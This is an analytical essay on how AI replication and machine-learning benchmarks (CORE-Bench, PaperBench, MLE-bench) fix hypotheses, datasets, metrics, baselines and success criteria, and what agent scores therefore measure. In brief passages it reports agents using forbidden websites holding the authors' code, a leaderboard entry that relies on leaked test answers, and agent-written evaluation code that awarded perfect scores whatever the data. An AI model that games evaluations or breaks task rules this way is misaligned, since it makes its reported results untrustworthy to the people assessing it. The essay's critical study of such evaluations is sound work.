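# Design decisions that paper-replication benchmarks make for AI agents

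## Replication benchmarks and the decisions behind an experiment

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare AI systems. Since 2024, several groups have built benchmarks from research work, mostly in machine learning. Four of these, CORE-Bench, PaperBench, MLE-bench and RE-Bench, figure in the argument over how much of that work AI systems can now do. In CORE-Bench and PaperBench, the agent has to obtain findings that a paper already reports, while in MLE-bench and RE-Bench it has to get a better score on a given task.

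An agent here is a language model that works towards a set goal over many steps, using tools such as a shell (a text window for typing commands to a computer). The software around the model, called its scaffold, provides the tools, the prompts and the loop it runs in. Scaffolds make a large difference to results. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that language models alone solved less than 5% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software faults, while agents solved over 30%. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

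People base large claims on these scores. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, put the chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. His evidence includes two of the four benchmarks. The best score on CORE-Bench rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025, and the best score on the 75 machine-learning competitions of *MLE-bench* (2024) rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in sixteen months. The AI company Anthropic also cites CORE-Bench in *When AI builds itself* (2026), and calls reproducing existing research a prerequisite for doing original research. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, proposed their benchmark as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which set out how those companies will handle dangerous capabilities. METR, an organisation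 that evaluates AI systems, built RE-Bench to test how well they do AI research and development. Two of the people who made CORE-Bench have since written, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), that benchmarks have been the main way of judging progress towards automated AI research.

### Reproduction and replication

CORE-Bench and PaperBench differ in what the agent receives. CORE-Bench tests reproduction, which means running the original authors' code and data to obtain their results again. PaperBench tests replication, which Starace and colleagues define as obtaining a paper's results with newly written code. Its agents get the paper but may not look at the original authors' code.

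Writers easily confuse running a paper's code with implementing the paper. Clark discusses CORE-Bench under a heading about implementing entire scientific papers, though the agent only installs the software that the existing code needs, runs the code, and looks up the answers in the output. Anthropic describes the same task as confirming that the model can "replicate" the results. The distinction matters here because the 95.5% score measures how well the model runs other people's code, not how well it writes such code.

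Reproducing a paper can be difficult even with its code and data. In a 2022 challenge, independent researchers tried to reproduce 28 machine-learning papers that came with both, and Siegel and colleagues count only 18 complete reproductions. In six cases, the researchers could not fully reproduce the results even after talking to the papers' authors. Starace and colleagues estimate that replication takes a human expert at least several days. Either task is substantial work for an agent, but it begins after somebody has decided which experiment to do.

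### The five decisions

That earlier work consists largely of five decisions. The researcher chooses a hypothesis (the claim to test), datasets (the examples for training the model and those for testing it), metrics (the quantities that stand in for what the researcher wants to measure), baselines (what the new method has to beat) and success criteria (the result that would count as support for the hypothesis).

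An example shows how much depends on these decisions. Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples to make it better at one kind of work. A common side effect is forgetting, where the model gets worse at things it could do before. Suppose a researcher has a new fine-tuning method, A, and wants to know whether it makes a model forget less than the established method, B. The model is a general assistant being fine-tuned to answer questions on tax law. Forgetting is a real research subject (two of the 20 papers in PaperBench deal with it), but the methods and all the numbers below are made up.

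| Decision | One defensible choice | Another defensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A forgets less than B after the same number of training steps | A forgets less than B once both have reached the same accuracy on tax questions |
| Datasets | Test old knowledge on a standard general-knowledge exam | Test it on the kinds of request that the assistant's users send most |
| Metrics | The net fall in accuracy on the old questions | The share of once-correct answers that are now wrong |
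| Baselines | B with the settings that its inventors published | B after as many trial runs to find good settings as A had |
| Success criteria | A has the smaller average loss over three runs | A's loss is smaller by more than the runs differ among themselves, and A learns tax law as well as B does |

None of the ten entries is a mistake. A researcher with a fixed compute budget has good reason to compare the methods after equal numbers of steps. But a method that barely changes the model will forget little and also learn little, and comparing at equal steps is not enough to distinguish it from a good one. Testing on the standard exam makes the result comparable with other papers, while testing on the users' requests comes closer to measuring the harm that forgetting would do in this case.

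The researcher picks the exam, which has 1,000 questions. Before fine-tuning, the model answers 800 of them correctly.

| Method | Still correct, of the 800 | Newly correct, of the other 200 | Total correct | Net fall in accuracy | Once-correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 80 | 780 | 2 points | 12.5% |
| B, published settings | 752 | 8 | 760 | 4 points | 6% |
| B, retuned | 784 | 6 | 790 | 1 point | 2% |

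If the metric is the net fall and the baseline is B with its published settings, A wins, 2 points against 4. With the same baseline, A loses if the metric is the number of answers that the model used to get right and now gets wrong, which is 100 for A and 48 for B. A's net fall is small because 80 newly correct answers make up for most of the loss. A critic would say that the net fall therefore doesn't measure forgetting, since it credits a method for teaching the model something new. The researcher could reply that users care about how often the assistant is right, not whether it is right on the same questions as last month. Both have a point, and debugging can't settle the disagreement.

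The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of metric. A looked good on net fall, but when B gets the same number of trial runs as A, B loses only 1 point to A's 2. Of the four combinations of metric and baseline, one favours A and three favour B, and the same correct code produced every figure in the table. A paper that reported only the combination favouring A would contain no false numbers. An agent that replicated that paper perfectly would get the same result, 2 points against 4, and would deserve full marks.

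### Design, execution and interpretation

Design is making the choices in the first table. Execution is producing the numbers in the second, which includes writing the training code, running it, and finding out why a run crashed. Interpretation is deciding what the numbers support, for instance whether "2 points against 4" supports the claim "A forgets less than B" or only "A loses less net accuracy than an untuned B on one exam". In practice the three overlap. A researcher who notices the 80 newly correct answers may go back and change the metric. The search for B's best settings can seem like routine execution even when it decides the result.

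Anthropic makes nearly the same distinction when it describes its own model, Claude. It reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in the judgement needed to choose goals. In one of its regular tests of execution alone, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible while the code still passes the same correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

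Most of the five decisions for that test are already made. The metric is running time, the baseline is the code as Claude receives it, and the checks tell an acceptable solution from a broken one. Claude supplies small hypotheses of the form "this change will make the code faster", each of which a timer can settle. Proposing them is more than typing, but the test for them is already provided, which was not true of the question about forgetting.

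Execution, too, involves several different abilities. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a human two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. OpenAI was assessing its own agents, and all three types of task are execution, so the figures bear on design only indirectly. Still, the variation is a reason to distrust any single figure for "research". TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists research judgement and experiment planning among the agents' remaining weaknesses.

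The research group Epoch AI has tried to deal with this by dividing the work of a frontier AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks, under six categories. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026) rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Epoch AI admits that the ratings are subjective. The list itself is easier to defend, because it lets a reader see which parts of the job a gain in a benchmark score covers and which it doesn't. The five decisions serve the same purpose on a smaller scale. For any benchmark, a reader can note whether its builders or the agent made each decision.

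### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where it was applied to things that can't be observed directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school mathematics word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. A model can score well on a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

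Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences with 29 expert reviewers. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. In 61.2%, the benchmark targeted a composite ability, one made up of several others, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each component of such an ability separately. The percentages are uncertain, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The recommendation does not depend on the percentages, though, and it fits research very well. Research ability is clearly a composite, and a single score for it can rise a long way because one component has improved.

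Siegel and colleagues claim that CORE-Bench has construct validity because its tasks correspond closely to work that researchers have to do. This seems right for computational reproducibility, the phenomenon they name. They also call reproduction a necessary step towards agents that do new research. An agent that cannot get a finished experiment to run is unlikely to be able to conduct one of its own, so a low score weakens any claim about automated research. A high score does not measure research ability as a whole, because new research also requires abilities that reproduction does not test.

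Content validity, one part of construct validity, bears directly on that step. Bean and colleagues define it as the degree to which a task covers all the important aspects of the phenomenon being measured. In *Measuring Data Science Automation*, Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025) examined coverage in a neighbouring field, the evaluation of AI systems on data science. They found that existing tests over-represent work towards a preset target, such as building a model to predict a given quantity, and that only a few give much room to open-ended exploration.

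Clark grants that every benchmark has its own flaws and asks readers to look at the trend across all of them. That is a fair answer to flaws that differ between benchmarks, because they will tend to cancel out, but a weaker answer to a gap that the benchmarks share. In all four of these benchmarks, people had made most of the five decisions before the agent began, so the scores may show little about an agent's ability to design an experiment.

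## CORE-Bench and PaperBench: the result to reach is given

Siegel and colleagues took the papers for CORE-Bench from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish a paper's code and data together with the software needed to run them. They started from 5,090 of these packages and kept 90: 37 from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine. Half are for developing agents and half for testing them. Before an agent starts on a paper, someone on the team has run the paper's code and knows the results.

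### A task in CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench bases its questions about each paper on the results folder from a successful run. One question is about the correlation between two variables in a plot of kitchen air quality in autumn. Another is about a neural network's accuracy on test data after a certain number of passes through its training data. Some require only the label on an axis. Each paper has one to eight questions, for a total of 181 across all papers. The agent gets credit for a task only if it answers all of its questions correctly, and at least one question in every task has an answer that nobody could guess.

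CORE-Bench has 270 tasks, one for each of its 90 papers at each of three difficulty levels. The questions about a paper are the same at every level, but the levels differ in how much of the work is already done for the agent.

| Level | What the agent receives | What it has to do | Best score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The complete output of a successful run | Find the answers in the output | 60.0% |
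| Medium | The code, written instructions, and a Dockerfile (a recipe from which a computer rebuilds the right software environment) | Run the given command, then find the answers | 57.8% |
| Hard | The code and a README file with the authors' instructions, but no Dockerfile | Install the software, work out the right command, run it, then find the answers | 21.5% |

All three scores come from one agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o in a scaffold that Siegel and colleagues had adapted to the benchmark. The score hardly changes from Easy to Medium, then falls by almost two thirds from Medium to Hard. In 2024, the agent evidently had little trouble running a prepared command but struggled to rebuild the software environment.

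In one failed attempt, for example, a paper's code needed a component that was present in version 0.6 of a software library, but the agent installed version 0.14.4 and got an error. It correctly suspected that it needed an older version and searched the web for the right one, but reached its $4 spending limit before finding it. Somebody who knew the version number could have got the agent past this error.

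Accuracy on CORE-Bench's Hard level is now near its ceiling. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Siegel and Narayanan, 2026) turns to other measures, such as efficiency and reliability, and to a corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1.

### Grading by prediction interval

Some programs give a slightly different result each time they run, for instance because they start from random numbers. To allow for this, Siegel and colleagues ran every paper's code three times by hand and computed a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. An agent's answer counts as correct if it falls within this interval.

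For results that vary in the usual bell-shaped way, the standard formula is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where m is the mean of the runs, s is their standard deviation, n is the number of runs, and t is a factor that grows as n shrinks. With three runs, t is about 4.3, and the interval comes to m ± 5s. Suppose that three runs give accuracies of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. The mean is 0.91 and the standard deviation 0.01, so the grader would accept anything from 0.86 to 0.96. The interval is wide because three runs are a poor guide to how much a result varies.

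Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary at all. For the others, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the benchmark's developers checked a run by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. The automatic grader had given the agent 78%. It had rejected some answers because the interval left no room for rounding errors, and others because the question allowed a second valid reading. The developers marked eight tasks as correct by hand and removed a ninth, which raised the score to 95%. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists both figures. Part of the final score therefore depends on people deciding, after the run, what counts as having reproduced a result.

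### Ten criteria, and no paper that fails

Siegel and colleagues chose the 90 papers by ten criteria. Each paper had to be publicly accessible, come from one of the three fields, and have code in Python or R with a README file. The code had to start with a fairly simple command, run in under 45 minutes, produce clearly labeled output, and fit with its data into 10 gigabytes. The results had to vary little between runs, and the team had to be able to reproduce them on its own machines.

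Most of these criteria keep the benchmark cheap to run and easy to grade. The last two also spare the agent a kind of judgement. The team rejected one package because a probability it computed was 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second. A researcher who got those two numbers would have to decide how to respond, perhaps by running the code twenty more times and reporting the average, looking for a bug, or concluding that the paper's claim rests on luck. An agent working on CORE-Bench never faces this choice because the team had already excluded the package.

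CORE-Bench also leaves out papers that don't reproduce. Siegel and colleagues explain that the benchmark measures whether an agent can get the results of running the code, not whether the numbers printed in the paper are right, so they saw no need to include them. Leaving these papers out also solves a practical problem, since each question needs a known answer, which comes from a successful run. To include a paper whose code fails, the team would have had to show that it fails for everybody and not only for them. They estimate that testing a single paper from outside CodeOcean can take a few hours.

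But it means that the agent never has to conclude that a result fails, which is often the right conclusion outside the benchmark. Siegel and colleagues collected surveys of papers whose code and data were available, and the share with reproducibility problems ranged from 3 of 17 in a survey of medical trials to 39 of 41 in one of geoscience papers. On CORE-Bench, an agent loses nothing if it keeps trying and never doubts the code. In the regrading of December 2025, the developers removed the ninth task because its code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked, so "this cannot be reproduced" had become the correct answer.

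### A task in PaperBench

An agent has more to do on PaperBench because it has to write the code. Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers from the small group that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had selected for a talk or a special mention. The agent receives the paper, an addendum, and a page of instructions. The addendum contains clarifications from the paper's authors, such as a detail they had left out or a note that part of the paper is out of scope. In the 2025 tests, the agent had twelve hours, a single graphics processor, internet access, and $1,000 of credit for using OpenAI's models in its experiments.

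Under the instructions, the agent should replicate as many of the paper's core contributions as it can, but experiments that appear only in the appendix don't count. Its numbers need not match the paper's exactly, as long as they show the same general trends within a reasonable margin of error. The ban on the authors' code also covers anyone else's replication. The team searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites and scored 10 of 646 runs as zero for using them.

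The agent submits a folder of code with a script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs everything. The team copies the folder to a fresh machine, runs the script there, and grades the results, so an agent can't get credit for typing the paper's numbers into a results file during its attempt. The scripts could run for up to twelve hours but took 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that the agents of 2025 left out most of the experiments.

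Starace and colleagues grade the result against a rubric that the agent doesn't see. The rubric is a list of requirements arranged as a tree. Two research engineers drafted the rubric for each paper, and one of the paper's authors checked and corrected it. The process took several weeks per paper.

### Which papers could enter

The 20 papers had to pass a series of filters, with GPT-4o doing the first sorting and people checking what was left. Starace and colleagues excluded:

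- papers without a substantial experiment, such as pure theory, and papers that mainly present new software
- papers whose experiments need more than one machine
- papers that depend on closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, or on anything else that is hard to get or changes quickly
- papers that need people to produce or label data
- papers that don't contain enough detail for somebody to replicate them from the text

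PaperBench also left out papers whose authors seemed unlikely to cooperate because of where they worked. Of the 42 authors contacted, 20 agreed to help with a rubric.

Each filter has a practical reason, and without them nobody could run the benchmark on a single machine. Together, though, they select for experiments with fully specified procedures. Unlike an experiment on a standard dataset, a study that needs human labels raises questions about who should do the labelling, what their instructions should be, and what happens when two of them disagree. A paper with missing detail forces the reader to work out what was done. The filters remove the worst of these cases, and the addendum fills some of the gaps in the remaining papers, but filling the rest still takes judgement. The last step may matter too, because an author who agrees to spend weeks on a rubric for replicating her paper is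 probably confident that it replicates.

### From a rubric to a score

The lowest entries in the tree, its leaves, are pass-or-fail requirements of three types. A Code Development leaf requires that the submission's code for some part of the paper looks correct. An Execution leaf requires that this part ran when the team started the script. A Result Match leaf requires that the output agrees with a particular finding. For example, one such leaf for one of the two papers on forgetting requires that removing a certain component from the paper's method lowers its score in every setup. A language model judges each leaf separately.

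Every entry in the tree also has a weight, which the rubric's writers set according to its importance compared with its neighbours. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it:

score of a branch = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where each s is the score of one entry directly below the branch and w is its weight. Repeating this up to the top of the tree gives the Replication Score.

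The made-up paper on fine-tuning reported that method A loses less accuracy than method B with B's published settings. A very small rubric for it might have three branches, with weights of 2, 1 and 2.

| Branch and its weight | Leaf | Type | Weight within branch | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods (2) | The code for A follows the paper | Code Development | 2 | 26.7% |
| Methods (2) | The code for B uses B's published settings | Code Development | 1 | 13.3% |
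| Comparison (1) | The script trains both models for the stated number of steps | Execution | 1 | 10% |
| Comparison (1) | The script tests both models on the exam | Execution | 1 | 10% |
| Finding (2) | A's net fall in accuracy is smaller than B's | Result Match | 1 | 40% |

Suppose an agent writes correct code for both methods, but its script crashes between training and the exam. It passes both leaves under Methods, one of the two under Comparison, and none under Finding. The three branches score 1, 0.5 and 0, so the total is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 5, or 50%.

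Suppose a different agent notices that B was never tuned. It gives B as many trial runs as A had, keeps the number of training steps the same, and completes the experiment without errors. It finds, as before, that the retuned B loses less than A. This agent fails both the leaf about B's published settings and the leaf about the finding. It scores 26.7 + 10 + 10, or about 47%, which is less than the score of the agent whose script crashed before producing any results.

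In a sense, the low score is fair, because the agent's job was to replicate the paper and it ran another experiment. It could have run the paper's comparison as well and kept all its marks, but the extra experiment would have earned none, because every leaf checks whether the submission conforms to the paper's design. PaperBench explicitly instructs the judge to treat the paper as the ground truth for what a correct implementation is. If a careful replication contradicts the paper, the submission fails the Result Match leaf just as it would if the agent had made a mistake. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics contain choices, and that many other rubrics for the same papers would be no less valid.

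### What the leaves count

The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves. Adding up the counts that Starace and colleagues give for each paper produces the following totals.

| Type of leaf | Number | Share of all leaves | Share without the largest rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | 3,674 | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| Execution | 4,076 | 49.0% | 35.6% |
| Result Match | 566 | 6.8% | 8.6% |

The third column is based on leaf counts, not score weights, so findings may make up much more or much less than 7% of a PaperBench score. In the made-up rubric, the finding is one leaf in five but carries 40% of the score. The totals also depend heavily on a single paper, about training neural networks to solve equations from physics. Its rubric has 1,963 leaves, of which 1,815 are Execution leaves, close to half of all the Execution leaves in the benchmark. The smallest rubric has 69 leaves, but each of the two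 papers counts for 5% of the final average.

The rubrics are most detailed about writing and running code, which account for more than nine in ten leaves. Starace and colleagues explain that a rubric could in principle consist only of Result Match leaves, since replicating a paper means matching its results. They added the other types to give partial credit, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

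### Scores since 2025

In PaperBench's main 2025 tests, the best agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had an average Replication Score of 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 came second with 13.2%, and the other four models scored below 10%. The best agent earned nearly all of its credit for code that looked correct. It scored 35.4% on Code Development leaves, but only 1.8% on Execution and 0.7% on Result Match.

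For comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one. Three people attempted each of four papers for a week, and only the best of the three continued. On the three papers where humans worked the full 48 hours, they scored 41.4%, while o1, in a scaffold that kept it from stopping early, scored 26.6%. The agent was ahead at first, but it made little progress after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because their score is the best of three attempts at each paper and they could use AI assistants.

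Even the humans matched few of the findings. They scored 72.4% on Code Development leaves, 20.4% on Execution and 8.9% on Result Match. Their Replication Score of 41.4% therefore mostly reflects how much of the code they wrote, not the share of the papers' results they confirmed.

These scores are out of date, because the Claude model behind the 21.0% dates from October 2024 and agents have improved a great deal since then. The higher scores that have appeared come from different tests. In *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), an agent called PaperCoder, using the model DeepSeek-R1, reached 60.34% on PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant in which nobody runs the submitted code and the judge marks only the Code Development leaves. That score covers five papers and counts the best of three attempts at each. The agent could also consult a library of techniques and working code that the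 researchers had extracted from related papers. Without the library, it scored 52.23%. Switching to Code-Dev alone raises scores substantially. With the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark.

*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, tested ten agent configurations on 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best configuration scored 59.08% with partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%). On 71 tasks, no configuration achieved full reproduction. The paper reports that agents often build plausible models and run the simulations, and that validation is their weakest stage. Its tasks differ from PaperBench's, so comparing 59.08% with 21.0% doesn't measure progress. Still, the gap between partial and full credit suggests that an agent can earn a partial score of around 60% while finishing very few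 papers.

### Who made each decision

| Decision | CORE-Bench | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The paper's authors. The agent can answer the questions without knowing it | The paper's authors. The instructions and the addendum say which experiments count |
| Datasets | The paper's authors, who supply them with the code | The paper's authors. The agent has to obtain and prepare them |
| Metrics | The paper's authors, whose code computes them. The benchmark's builders choose which outputs to ask about | The paper's authors. The agent writes the code that computes them |
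| Baselines | The paper's authors, who have already programmed them | The paper's authors. The agent programs them as the paper describes |
| Success criteria | The benchmark's builders, who require every answer to fall within the prediction interval | The benchmark's builders and one of the paper's authors, who write the leaves and set the weights |

The agent makes none of the five decisions in either benchmark, although it has more room for judgment in PaperBench. It can't see the rubric there, so it has to work out which of the paper's results matter most and divide its twelve hours accordingly. Starace and colleagues found that all the agents they tested in 2025 were bad at this. The agent is only choosing which of somebody else's experiments to do first, but that choice requires some understanding of what the paper is meant to show. CORE-Bench requires hardly any such understanding,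 since an agent can report the label on an axis without knowing what the figure is for.

The success criteria differ from the other four decisions because the benchmark's builders had to replace the authors' criteria with their own. When the inventors of method A first compared it with method B, the experiment was worth doing because B might have turned out to forget less. When an agent repeats the comparison for a benchmark, the graders already have the answer, and they will count a result that goes against A as the agent's failure.

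## MLE-bench and RE-Bench: the score to raise is given

On MLE-bench and RE-Bench, the agent has to raise a score, or lower it if the score measures error. The metric is fixed in advance, but the agent can choose almost any method. It doesn't have to match a particular result, and the best possible result may be unknown. On PaperBench, by contrast, an agent can lose marks for improving on a paper's experiment.

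### A competition in MLE-bench

The tasks in *MLE-bench* come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to solve prediction problems, often for prize money. A team at OpenAI started from 5,673 finished competitions, set aside the less strictly vetted ones that Kaggle's users had organised, and screened the remaining 586 by hand, keeping 75. They excluded competitions whose grading they couldn't replicate or whose data they couldn't sensibly re-split into training and test sets. The subjects range from recognising dog breeds in photographs to finding ink on ancient scrolls.

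Each task consists of a description, a dataset, grading code, and a copy of the leaderboard showing how well human competitors did. In Random Acts of Pizza, one of the easier competitions, the agent has to predict which people succeeded when they asked strangers on the internet for a free pizza. It reads the description, which includes the metric, and trains a model on requests with known outcomes. It then uses the model to predict the outcomes of other requests and submits the predictions as a table. The grading code scores the predictions against the true outcomes, which the agent hasn't seen. In the 2024 tests, the agent had 24 hours and a single graphics processor for each competition.

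Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases MLE-bench uses a new test set, usually made by holding back 10% of the public training data. Agents are therefore often scored on different test examples from the humans on the leaderboard, although the OpenAI team checked that a sample submission scored about the same on both sets.

MLE-bench has few rules on method. The predictions must come from a model that the agent has built, not from its own general knowledge, and the agent may not look up other people's solutions. Testini and colleagues count MLE-bench among the tests that score only the final output, so an agent can do well by working in a way that no human would.

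### Medals as the success criterion

Kaggle gives medals to the best competitors, and MLE-bench applies the same thresholds to agents.

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 additional teams |
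| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 additional teams |

MLE-bench's headline score is the percentage of an agent's attempts that earn any medal. This is a high standard, since only nine people had won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions when the benchmark was built. But some of the competitions are years old, so agents have newer tools than the original competitors had.

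A medal also depends on the other teams. The cutoff for bronze is 96th place in a competition with 240 teams and 100th place in one with 999. *MLE-bench* lists three competitions in which the top and median scores are almost the same, so a tiny improvement can take an agent from the middle of the leaderboard to a medal. The agent doesn't have to consider whether an improvement that small would matter to anyone using the model.

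The choice of metric can even change which agent comes first. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, compared their own agent with others on 30 of the 75 competitions. Their main metric was percentile rank:

P = (N − R) / (N − 1) × 100

where N is the number of entries on the leaderboard and R is the agent's place. After 24 hours, AIRA2 had an average percentile rank of 81.5%, ahead of an agent called CobraAgent with 72.7%. But CobraAgent won medals in 78.9% of its attempts, and AIRA2 in only 72.2%. (AIRA2 won far more golds, 41.1% against 16.7%.) Hambardzumyan and colleagues have a sound reason for preferring percentile rank, which is that a rise from the 5th to the 55th percentile is real progress but often wins no medal. It is also the metric on which their agent wins. The comparison is uneven in another way, because AIRA2 used eight graphics processors and CobraAgent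 one.

### Scores since 2024

The best agent in the original tests was OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, which won medals in 16.9% of its attempts. AIDE is built for Kaggle competitions and repeatedly prompts the model to improve its earlier programs. Results depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds, which often stopped early despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. With eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview won at least one medal in 34.1% of the competitions.

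In April 2026, the highest score on the official *MLE-bench* leaderboard was 77.78%, achieved by Disarray, an agent that combines four models from three companies. The leaderboard marks this entry for "known leakage", meaning its developers acknowledge using test answers that were accidentally exposed in some competitions. The best score without this mark was 61.33%, which two agents shared. Clark's figure of 64.4% is between these two scores.

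The maintainers list four competitions whose files leak answers. One is Random Acts of Pizza, where the data include the username of the person who gave the pizza, if known. A username there means that somebody gave a pizza, so an agent can use this field to make perfect predictions. The four competitions are 5.3% of the benchmark, so these leaks explain at most a third of the gap between 77.78% and 61.33%.

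The pizza case shows what can go wrong when the dataset and the metric are fixed. A researcher studying what makes a request persuasive would remove the field that names the giver, because nobody can know the giver before the pizza arrives. That would be a good decision about the dataset, but on MLE-bench it would lower the agent's score.

Another worry is that models may have read the winners' solutions, which competitors often publish. To test this, the OpenAI team rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. This is decent evidence that GPT-4o wasn't relying on recognising a competition and recalling its solution, but the team doesn't claim the same of later models.

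### The agent's own validation split

MLE-bench leaves one part of evaluation design to the agent. Human competitors on Kaggle can often submit up to five times a day and see a score each time. An agent on MLE-bench can send its predictions to a validation server as often as it likes, but the server only checks the file format and doesn't return a score. To compare programs, the agent has to set aside some of its labelled data as a validation set and score them itself. At the end, it has to choose which attempt to submit.

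AIDE estimates how good a program is using five-fold cross-validation, a standard technique. It divides the labelled data into five parts and trains the model five times, each time leaving out a different part and testing on it. The estimate is the average of the five scores.

Choosing the attempt with the best validation score sounds safe, but it favours lucky attempts. Suppose an agent writes 101 programs for a yes-or-no prediction problem. One hundred of them have a true accuracy of 80%, and one has a true accuracy of 81%. The agent tests each program on 1,000 validation examples. The standard error of a score is then

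√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the luckiest of the hundred ordinary programs will score about 2.5 standard errors above its true accuracy on average, which is roughly 83.2%. The better program will usually score around 81% and lose. The agent submits an ordinary program and believes that it is three points better than it is. Writing more programs makes this worse, because the luckiest score keeps rising.

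Overfitting, like luck, can make a model's validation score look better than its performance on new data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) considers an agent that trains one model after another and checks each against the same validation data. The agent may be overfitting, which means tuning its models to those particular examples.

In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o's medal rate rose to 11.8% when it had 100 hours per competition instead of 24, but the number of medals sometimes fell from one hour to the next. *MLE-bench* attributes these falls to AIDE's imperfect way of selecting its best attempt, which replaced programs good enough for a medal with worse ones.

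Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how much this lowers the medal rate. They ran several agents on the 22 easiest competitions, using cross-validation to guide the search. If each agent had submitted the attempt with the best test score, the medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the search method. By comparison, the paper's improvements to the scaffold raised the best medal rate by about 8 points, from 39.6% to 47.7%. No real agent can choose by test score, and some attempts chosen that way would just have been lucky on the test set, so 9 to 13 points is the most that better selection could gain from the same attempts. Even so, the agents often found better programs than the ones they submitted.

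In the later AIRA2 work, Hambardzumyan and colleagues no longer let the agent run its own evaluation. Before each task began, they randomly split the labelled data into three parts. The agent trained its models on the first part, 80% of the data. The scaffold tested each program on the second part, told the agent only the score, and used the third part once, at the end, to choose the submission. The same agent, running on Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, did much better with this setup.

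| Who evaluates the programs | Percentile rank, 24 hours | Percentile rank, 72 hours | Medal rate, 24 hours | Medal rate, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56.8% | 56.3% | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| The scaffold, on fixed and hidden data | 71.8% | 76.0% | 57.8% | 61.1% |

The paper's text gives slightly lower gains in percentile rank than this table, 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. In both sets of figures, the two extra days of work led to almost no improvement when the agent evaluated itself, but a clear improvement when it didn't.

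Toledo and colleagues had described the gap between validation and test scores as overfitting. The AIRA2 team, which includes many of the same people, now attributes it to noise. When submissions were chosen by their scores on the second part of the data, test results kept improving, whereas they should have worsened if the agent had been tuning its programs to that part. Choosing by the unseen third part made little difference. According to the team, agents had been comparing programs on inconsistent splits, so some programs won by luck. Others won through bugs, such as evaluation code written by the agent that gave a perfect score whatever the data, which no later program could beat. The team adds that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more compute.

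Whether the cause was overfitting or noise matters little for experimental design. Comparing all candidates on the same data is a basic precaution, and the agent did much worse when it had to arrange the comparison itself. The experiment can't show which precaution helped most, because it changed several things at once, or whether newer models would take it unprompted, because this part used only one model.

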